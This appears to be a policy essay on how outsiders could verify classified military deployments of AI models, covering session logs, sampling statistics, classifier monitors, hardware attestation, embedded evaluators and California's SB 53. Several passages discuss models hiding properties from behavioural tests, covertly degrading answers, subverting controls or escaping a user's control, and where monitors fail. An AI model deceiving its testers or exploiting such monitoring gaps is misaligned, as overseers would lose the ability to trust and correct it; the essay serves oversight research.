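The Pentagon can test a model and read its replies, but this doesn't reveal everything the developer trained into it. Government lawyers argued in the appeal that the software might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model might give worse answers on a topic its developer disliked, without any indication that it was doing so. Nobody produced evidence that Claude does this, and the California court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

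Judge Gregory Katsas, who heard the appeal, thought the concern remained even without a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model is unpredictable and that AI three months later "will be totally different from the AI of today". His court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

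Katsas's point about new models matters for anyone checking a deployment, because Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model is static doesn't cover the model that replaces it. That evidence is a good answer to the fear that Claude might change in the middle of an operation, but testers have to start again each time a new model arrives.

### Google's adjustable filters

According to 9to5Google, Google promised to "assist in adjusting" its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Alex Turner mentioned the same commitment in a public complaint about the deal, which Fortune (2026) quoted.

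A duty to assist could be fairly innocent. Filters built for the public will block plenty of legitimate military work, so a customer would want them changed. The government could also ask Google to make a filter stricter. But the reported wording does not establish who operates the filters day to day, whether Google can refuse a change, or whether anyone records changes.

An auditor's test of Google's filters is valid only for the settings in force that day. A useful record would list every adjustment by date, with the old and new settings and the name of whoever requested it. Without that record, a reviewer who found a prohibited session could not tell whether the filter had failed or somebody had switched it off.

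The table brings together what each party can observe in the two arrangements that the companies have described in some detail.

| | OpenAI's cloud | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The output of its own classifiers. Cleared staff may be able to read sessions, but the extent is not public. | Nothing after delivery, unless the agency reports a problem or lets a cleared engineer in. |
| Hosting contractor | Not public. | It runs the platform and may help to test new models. Whether it can read prompts is not public. |
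| Government user | Their own prompts, replies and refusals. The agency may hold logs for everyone. | The same. The agency also runs its own tests before deployment. |
| Outsider | Company statements and a heavily redacted contract. | Court filings and company statements. |

### Why the public model is a poor guide

The California court's order helps explain why tests of public Claude reveal so little about what Claude Gov would refuse. The order describes three layers of protection in commercial Claude: the model's training, real-time safeguards that can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov differs in all three. Its training makes it refuse less, and its monitor cannot intervene. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, although Anthropic's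 two red lines stayed in place.

Suppose a researcher asks public Claude in 100 different ways for help breaking into a foreign computer network, and Claude refuses 98 times. Some of those refusals may come from a safeguard that Claude Gov doesn't have, and others from training that Anthropic has since changed. Many of the requests might also be allowed under the Pentagon's terms. The 98% refusal rate is therefore not an estimate of anything on the classified network.

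In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Public health staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The same question from the agency could therefore get a different response depending on the version of Claude and its settings.

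Public tests are more informative about abilities, which light fine-tuning rarely removes.

A paired test would give much better evidence about refusals. A cleared tester could put the same prompts to both models and publish only the refusal rate for each category, such as surveillance or weapons design. The prompts could be unclassified, and the results would not describe any real operation. The agency would still have to agree to publication and might object that the rates would help an enemy, though that would be harder to argue about a single overall figure.

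### Complete logs

A complete log is the best evidence of how people use a model. For each session, it would record who made the request and when, the prompt and reply, the files and tools the model used, and the versions of the model and its filters. A reviewer with the log could find the mosque search, see the list of phones it returned, and check whether the analyst then followed one of them.

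A log can omit whole systems even if every entry in it is accurate. To guard against this, an agency can number sessions in sequence and store a hash of the previous entry with each new one, so that a later deletion breaks the chain. It can also compare the number of sessions with an independent measure, such as the computing time the host charged for. These steps make it harder to remove a session unnoticed, but they depend on someone outside the unit holding a copy of the hashes.

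Logs are also weak evidence of purpose, which matters when the contract forbids only "intentional" surveillance. They end when the model's reply leaves the system, so a reviewer would also need the weapon system's records to find out whether a person approved a strike.

Reading everything is impractical on a busy network. Reviewers can take a random sample, or let a classifier choose what they read.

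### Random sampling by cleared reviewers

**Illustration 1: a sample with no violations.** Suppose an agency logs a million sessions in a year. Cleared reviewers draw 3,000 of them at random and find no violations. (The numbers in both illustrations are invented.) If the true share of sessions that break the rules is *p*, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

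*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

In a million sessions, that is about 1,000 violations. A handy approximation is to divide three by the size of the sample.

The bound means that if there had been more than about 1,000 violations, a sample this clean would have come up less than 5% of the time. The true number could be zero. This result would be reassuring about a widespread practice, such as a whole unit routinely tracking Americans, but much less so about rare abuses. If there were 100 violations in the million sessions, a sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. To lower the upper bound to 100, the reviewers would have to read about 30,000 sessions and find no violations.

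Counting sessions also gives every violation the same weight, even though one search of a location database can expose thousands of people. Reviewers might reasonably sample more heavily from units with access to such data.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they spot only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2,000. It also assumes that they draw their sample from a complete list of sessions, which may be the hardest condition to meet on a classified network, because a random sample would include sessions from many secret programmes. The reviewers might be government inspectors, cleared company staff or embedded outside auditors, but few people have access to every programme. If the agency removes the sessions that its reviewers are not allowed to see, the result no longer covers the most secret work.

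### What a classifier can and cannot find

**Illustration 2: a good classifier and a rare violation.** Suppose that 100 of the same million sessions break the rules. A classifier detects 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions.

| | Violations | Other sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

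The classifier flags about 10,100 sessions, of which 95, fewer than one in a hundred, are real violations. Innocent sessions outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

The classifier is still very useful. A reviewer who read the 10,100 flagged sessions would expect to find 95 violations, compared with one in 10,100 sessions chosen at random. At five minutes per session, one cleared reviewer would need about 840 hours, or 21 full working weeks, to read all the flagged sessions. If engineers could cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% without losing detection, the number of flags would fall to about 1,100.

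A false alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic for military use, because lawful intelligence work involves a lot of talk about targets, weapons and surveillance. The illustration also helps explain why the Pentagon dislikes filters that block requests automatically, since this one would have stopped almost 10,000 legitimate tasks to prevent 95 violations. A company that wants to keep its customer may well choose to flag sessions instead, which only helps if someone reads the flags.

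OpenAI could make its verification claim much easier to assess by releasing how many sessions its classifiers covered, how many they flagged, and how many of the flagged sessions a person read. It could measure the detection rate by planting test violations and counting how many the classifiers caught. Reviewers should also sample sessions the classifiers did not flag, to learn what they miss.

### Hardware attestation

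Logs and samples show how people use a model. Attestation can establish whether the model on the network is the one somebody tested, using cryptographic evidence from hardware that a particular program or model is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system of this kind around a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. It works in stages:

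1. The developer sends its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor sends in encrypted test code and data. Neither has to show its material to the other.
2. The hardware runs the tests. It then signs a statement that binds together the hashes of the model, the test code, the data and the result, using a key that nobody can extract.
3. The system publishes the signed statement in a log that others can inspect.
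4. When someone later uses the model, the hardware checks that its hash matches the tested one and refuses to continue if it does not. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

Attestation could prove that the version of Claude Gov on a secret network was the exact version that received a particular test score, since any fine-tuning after the test would change the hash. If the sealed area also contained the filters, attestation could show which settings were in force for a given reply, so an adjustment of the kind Google has reportedly agreed to make would be detectable. An agency could release the hash without revealing any prompts, although it might consider even its choice of model sensitive.

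The prototype is a long way from that. Schnabl and colleagues tested it with a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The sealed system produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor produced 202 a second and cost $0.12. Most of the difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, and they expect suitable graphics hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times. They noted in 2025 that such hardware did not yet support sealed areas across several graphics processors, which the largest models need.

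Users also have to trust whoever makes the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack some sealed systems. In the prototype, users had to trust Amazon. If Claude Gov used the same technology on Amazon's classified cloud, the company hosting the model would also be vouching for it. Using hardware from several makers would reduce the dependence on any one company, but would create more places where the model or the test data could leak.

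Even perfect attestation would not reveal a violation. The hardware would sign the reply to an illegal search as readily as any other.

### Behavioural tests

The government already runs behavioural tests, in which testers prompt a model and examine its replies, before it deploys Claude. These tests are well suited to some of the questions in a classified deployment, such as how often a model refuses surveillance requests, whether it can write working attack code, or how often it confuses civilian and military vehicles in a set of images.

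Behavioural tests are much weaker evidence that a property is absent than that it is present. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model which hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. Testing with more prompts may expose clumsy deception, but it can't rule out skilful deception. This limit applies equally to the developer's worry that a model might have goals of its own and the Pentagon's worry that it might have hidden restrictions.

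Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim someone draws from it. Anthropic's 2025 assurance about the testing of Claude Gov is fragile in the first sense. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish fragile assurances from false ones, so this one may still be true. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain capability or is biased against a certain group.

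To check for hidden properties, they also want testers to examine the model's internal workings. One method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%, about as accurate as the classifier in the second illustration. As in that illustration, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. The probes were also designed to detect dishonesty, so they shouldn't be expected to detect an honest model helping an analyst break the rules.

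Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. The methods also require access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent testers rarely get. Another of their proposals, comparing a model before and after a round of training, would suit a government-only model particularly well. Anthropic could let cleared testers examine both Claude Gov and the commercial model it came from and look for changes beyond the intended drop in refusals. They could start with the unintended cooperation with misuse that Anthropic found in its own audit.

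## What independent auditors can see and report

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work on site, with access to internal models, data and some staff. Such evaluators can tell the public things it would not learn from a company's own statements. But the assessments described so far concern how the companies train their models and use them internally. An audit of a model on a classified network would need different access and the consent of both the customer and the company.

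### What an audit would need

An auditor needs a criterion, a statement specific enough that evidence could contradict it. "The Pentagon uses OpenAI's models responsibly" is too vague. "Between June 1 and August 31, nobody used the system to follow a particular American's movements" is specific enough, and would test the main promise in OpenAI's March additions. The auditor would have to decide beforehand how to count disputed cases such as the mosque search, because otherwise the result would depend on how the auditor read the clause.

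The auditor would also need the signed contract, with its amendments and any classified annex, and the logs and filter settings of the running system. The company and the agency each control part of this evidence. OpenAI could show an auditor what its classifiers flagged, but the Pentagon would have to show what happened to a list of coordinates after the model produced it. The audit would therefore need the consent of both organizations being audited.

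Needing a clearance makes it harder for an auditor to be independent. A private organisation cannot apply for one itself, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. For a Pentagon deployment, the obvious sponsors are the Pentagon and the AI company. People with clearances also often have to submit writing about their work for government review before publishing it, so the customer might be able to remove parts of the auditor's report.

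An auditor in that position needs at least the right to say that material was removed and whether the findings depended on it. The auditor also should not rely on either party for income or future work.

No organisation is known to have carried out an audit like this. Even METR, the evaluator with the deepest access, said in an earlier note about its role that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

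### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, says that METR has "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

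Anthropic describes the purpose as sharing evidence and conclusions about "the risks involved in building our models". This is very different from checking what a customer does with a finished model.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large study at Anthropic, which shows that an evaluator can learn a lot inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

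METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study. Anthropic left the main conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, explaining that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced METR's new access, so the current redaction terms may be different.

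Even with heavy redactions, an evaluator who has read the private text can tell readers when the public one is misleading. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

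Comparing a company's public account of a Pentagon contract with the signed text would be the same kind of work. OpenAI's description of its restriction on intelligence agencies is an obvious one to check.

METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's evidence in a May 2026 review of the part of the February Risk Report about automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests.

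*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough to be one. The company could revoke any authority METR has over it, although Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure of ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

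The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But METR's May review is some evidence that it will publish findings unwelcome to its host, and it also disclosed the ties that Gyges objects to. METR's lack of authority is the more serious problem for an audit of government work, since it could not demand a contract or log that Anthropic wanted to withhold.

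### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. The four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

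*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement as saying that OpenAI's first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". That focus does not include customers' use of finished models, including the Pentagon's.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information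 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

That last right would be useful in a government audit, because either a confirmation that "our engineers can stop a session on the classified network" or a published refusal to confirm it would be worth having.

Transluce has agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI beginning in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, using a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased. They will also read transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve the staff and will provide computing and workspace, but it pays no fee. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what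 it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Disagreements can go up to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A model that OpenAI supplied only to the Pentagon would be neither internal-only nor released to the public, so the wording of this restriction leaves the same kind of gap as Anthropic's phrase "publicly deployed". An auditor negotiating access to government work should ask for a clause that names such models.

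In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). METR and OpenAI have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI watch and correct training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

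The announcement disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

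| Evaluator | Scope | Limits on publication | Government or classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from building models, beginning with how far AI speeds up research | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Not the subject of either report METR published in November |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Outside OpenAI's stated focus |
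| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | The same, plus the rule on confirming what staff say | Outside OpenAI's stated focus |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | The same, plus no results on internal-only models | Outside OpenAI's stated focus, and unmentioned in Transluce's terms |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Outside OpenAI's stated focus |

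### What employee-like access would reveal about classified use

An evaluator with an employee's access can see no more than employees can. Anthropic has sworn that its staff cannot see how anyone uses Claude Gov after delivery, so METR's six people could not find the mosque search, even if Anthropic trusted them completely.

Independent auditors might be able to answer several open questions without a security clearance. Anthropic could let them test Claude Gov before it goes to the government, or examine the versions whose alignment the February report listed as "unknown". They could also ask to see whether the Responsible Scaling Officer reviewed the Pentagon contract, and what the unclassified part of the review concluded.

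OpenAI could offer auditors more because it runs the safety stack for the Pentagon deployment. An assessor with the right clearance, rather than OpenAI's own staff, could run the test with planted violations. An outsider would then have tested OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines. The company already plans to give assessors access to monitoring systems, but these cover its internal use of models.

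Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside companies because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. The argument applies equally to the Pentagon, which, along with its contractors, controls much of what surrounds the model. An evaluator based only at the AI company would miss that part of the system.

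When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that auditors need skill and a repeatable method as well as access. Such a method is especially hard to arrange on a classified network.

### How Anthropic's policy treats secret material

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own rules on what the company may remove from a Risk Report and who may check. These rules matter for Claude Gov because the February Risk Report covered it.

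Under section 3.5 of the policy, Anthropic may redact material to comply with "national security restrictions" or contractual obligations to third parties. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore justify a redaction even if the information is not classified. Anthropic may also redact to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and the list is not exhaustive. The company promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version. It also aims to give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general.

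If a future report's section on Claude Gov contains a redaction, readers can ask whether the law or a contract required it. A contractual redaction is worth pursuing because the Pentagon could agree to release the passage without declassifying anything.

External review comes under section 3.6. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but it has to obtain one only if two conditions are both met:

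- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** Anthropic has to conclude that the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in pace for reasons that probably involve automation.
- **The report is "significantly redacted".** The redactions have to leave out so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, can decide that this is so.

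Neither condition concerns government customers. Anthropic could redact every line about Claude Gov without having to seek a review, as long as no model in the report had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold, so the difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two" was substantive.

The Trust can also request a public or private review of any Risk Report, or of one section. A journalist or legislator could ask whether the Trust has ever requested a review of the material on Claude Gov.

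When a full review takes place, the reviewer gets a nearly complete report. Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights, so it can't withhold material just because it is sensitive. This generally lets the reviewer see trade secrets, but the law forbids Anthropic to show classified material to a reviewer without clearance. If a report depended on a classified annex, that reviewer might be missing the same information as the public.

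Reviewers also have a duty of secrecy that covers "matters of national security". They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They are supposed to comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons given, the balance with the public interest, and whether any redaction affects a point they dispute with the company. So a cleared reviewer could write that a redaction was unjustified and important, but might not be able to explain why.

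Outside reviewers can check redactions that protect ordinary corporate secrets. METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report justified on balance and accurately marked. Anthropic later gave METR the complete sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) judged its redactions against four set criteria. Anthropic chose to allow both reviews and was free to share the full text each time.

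### Scores based on public documents

Several groups avoid the problem of access by grading companies on what they publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, describes how SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

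The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored only 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about vague thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after these scores were published, so its score does not apply to the current version.

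In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined conduct as well as policy. Companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, on matters such as testing, security and reporting. The researchers turned these into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

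A zero on that scale means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the commitment. Some companies that scored zero may have had good security but said little about it, since describing defences can help an attacker. The researchers sensibly concluded that a company making a public promise should also publish evidence that it has kept it.

This method does not work for classified deployments. The company may be legally barred from publishing the evidence, so a zero could mean that it broke its promise, kept it or had no relevant deployment. A high score would be no more informative. SaferAI grades the text of a framework, and the grade is the same whether or not the framework covers Claude Gov and the Pentagon's use of it.

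Scoring can still help at an earlier stage. A grader could add criteria for whether each framework mentions government-only models, whether the company publishes its exceptions, and whether it discloses that a contract overrides the usage policy. The grader could check all of these from public documents.

### Cleared auditors who publish only a conclusion

If the evidence has to stay secret, an auditor with a security clearance could examine it and publish only the result. Shareholders already accept something similar when a company's financial auditor publishes a short opinion and keeps the working papers private.

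*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) makes a general case for giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. It argues that transparency alone cannot show whether developers' safety claims are accurate, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Publishing the level would give readers some idea of how thorough the audit was, even if they never saw the evidence.

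The obvious objection is that the public would then have to trust the auditor. Cotra, an evaluator who has worked on METR's investigations, develops this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust every difficult judgment call. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a poor one, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

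Cotra also thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules and can lose their licences or be sued if they do the job badly. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies' claims about it are often too imprecise to verify. A one-line opinion on such a claim would therefore mostly reflect the auditor's own judgment.

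But her argument is about loss of control, and many contract terms raise simpler questions. Reviewers who read a session log can usually tell whether an analyst tracked a named person's phone, even if lawyers would disagree about the mosque search. An audit that reports only a verdict is much more defensible for these questions than for whether Claude Gov is "safe".

The auditor could also publish far more than a verdict without revealing an operation:

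- the criterion, word for word, and the dates covered
- how many sessions the auditor sampled, and how
- how many violations the auditor found
- whether the agency withheld any programmes from the sample
- who sponsored the clearances and who paid
- who reviewed the report before publication, and whether they removed anything that affected the conclusion

Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so a template for disclosures of this kind already exists. The agency might object to disclosing the number of sessions because it shows how heavily a unit uses AI, but a rounded figure would be enough.

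Readers would still have to trust that the reviewers recognised the violations they read. A second team could test that.

**Illustration 3: two teams and one sample.** Suppose two cleared teams separately read the same 3,000 sessions (the numbers are again invented). Team A finds 12 violations and Team B finds 10, including 8 that Team A also found. Team A therefore found 80% of the violations that Team B found. If it found 80% of all the violations, the total is about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. The teams found 14 different violations between them, so they probably missed about one.

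If only 4 had matched, Team A's catch rate would have been 40% and the estimated total 30. The teams would have found 18 and missed about 12, and readers would have good reason to doubt the audit.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that no violation is much harder to spot than the others. If both teams tend to miss the same violations, for example because the same agency trained them, the estimate will be too low. It would be better to draw the second team from an organisation with a different sponsor and different training.

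Evaluators would also have to show that they can protect secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Auditors of classified work would read the material on government premises, which reduces this risk but would make them depend on the agency for all documents, logs and workspace.

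## What regulators, government testers and legislators can check

Private auditors need an invitation, but some public bodies can demand documents and some government officials already hold security clearances. Few have both advantages. State and European regulators can punish a company for a false safety claim but have no access to American classified networks. Most officials who do have access work for the same government that is using the models.

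### What California makes developers publish

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required each "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The term covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

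In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. xAI had passed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. SpaceX's purchase of xAI probably puts it over the second, because affiliates' revenue counts. Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework partly for SB 53, which suggests it expects the law to cover it.

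SB 53 covers government-only models more clearly than Anthropic's own policy does. Anthropic promises Risk Reports on "publicly deployed" models. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available "to a third party" for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A federal agency is a third party in the ordinary sense, so supplying Claude Gov to the Pentagon appears to count. SB 53 also requires the developer's framework to apply to its frontier models, with no exception for those that only a government can buy. Fine-tuned models remain covered because the law's computing total includes the original training run.

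When a large developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Outsiders can easily check whether there is a report on the government-only model. If there isn't one, the company may argue that the model is below the computing threshold, that the modification was not substantial, or that a federal contract prevents publication. It could say which of these applies without revealing anything secret. The company has some control over what counts as a substantial modification, because the law lets each developer describe in its framework how it decides this.

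Even a complete report might not mention the government's terms, because it only has to list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which don't include an exception negotiated with one agency.

### Where national security limits the California law

A developer may redact its published documents to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general could therefore ask for the redacted text later, although the federal government would probably object if that text was classified.

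SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. To meet that definition, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

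A lawful American airstrike that killed 60 people would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, even if a model had picked the target. An unlawful strike might fall outside it too, because the Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as leaving out violence that a human directs, at any scale. But if a model on a classified network escaped its user's control and killed as many people, the federal exclusion would be a weak defence, because losing control of a model is hard to describe as a lawful government activity. SB 53 has no procedure for deciding whether a federal activity was lawful, and a state official would struggle to decide without the classified facts.

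Section 5(d) sets the act's broadest limit. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in such a contract might therefore override the duty to publish a transparency report. "Strictly" suggests that the company could not comply with both, so a clause that merely made publication awkward should not be enough. Outsiders would have difficulty testing a claim of conflict because they would need to read the contract.

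California also collects information that it does not publish. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise national security. The 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so the duty is of little use if the developer cannot see what happens on the Pentagon's network.

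### Whether a false claim about a government-only model breaks the law

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements or complies with its framework. It also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models and how the developer manages that risk.

Suppose a large developer announces in 2026 that its framework covers every model it supplies, including one on a secret network, after the officer in charge of the framework has ruled in writing that the secret model falls outside it. The announcement would probably break the law, because which models a framework covers is part of how the company implements it, and the claim would lead people to believe the company had assessed a model it had exempted.

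One of the company's possible defences is that a statement does not violate the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That could protect a spokesperson who read an ambiguous phrase such as "publicly deployed" too generously, but it would be hard to rely on after a written ruling against that reading.

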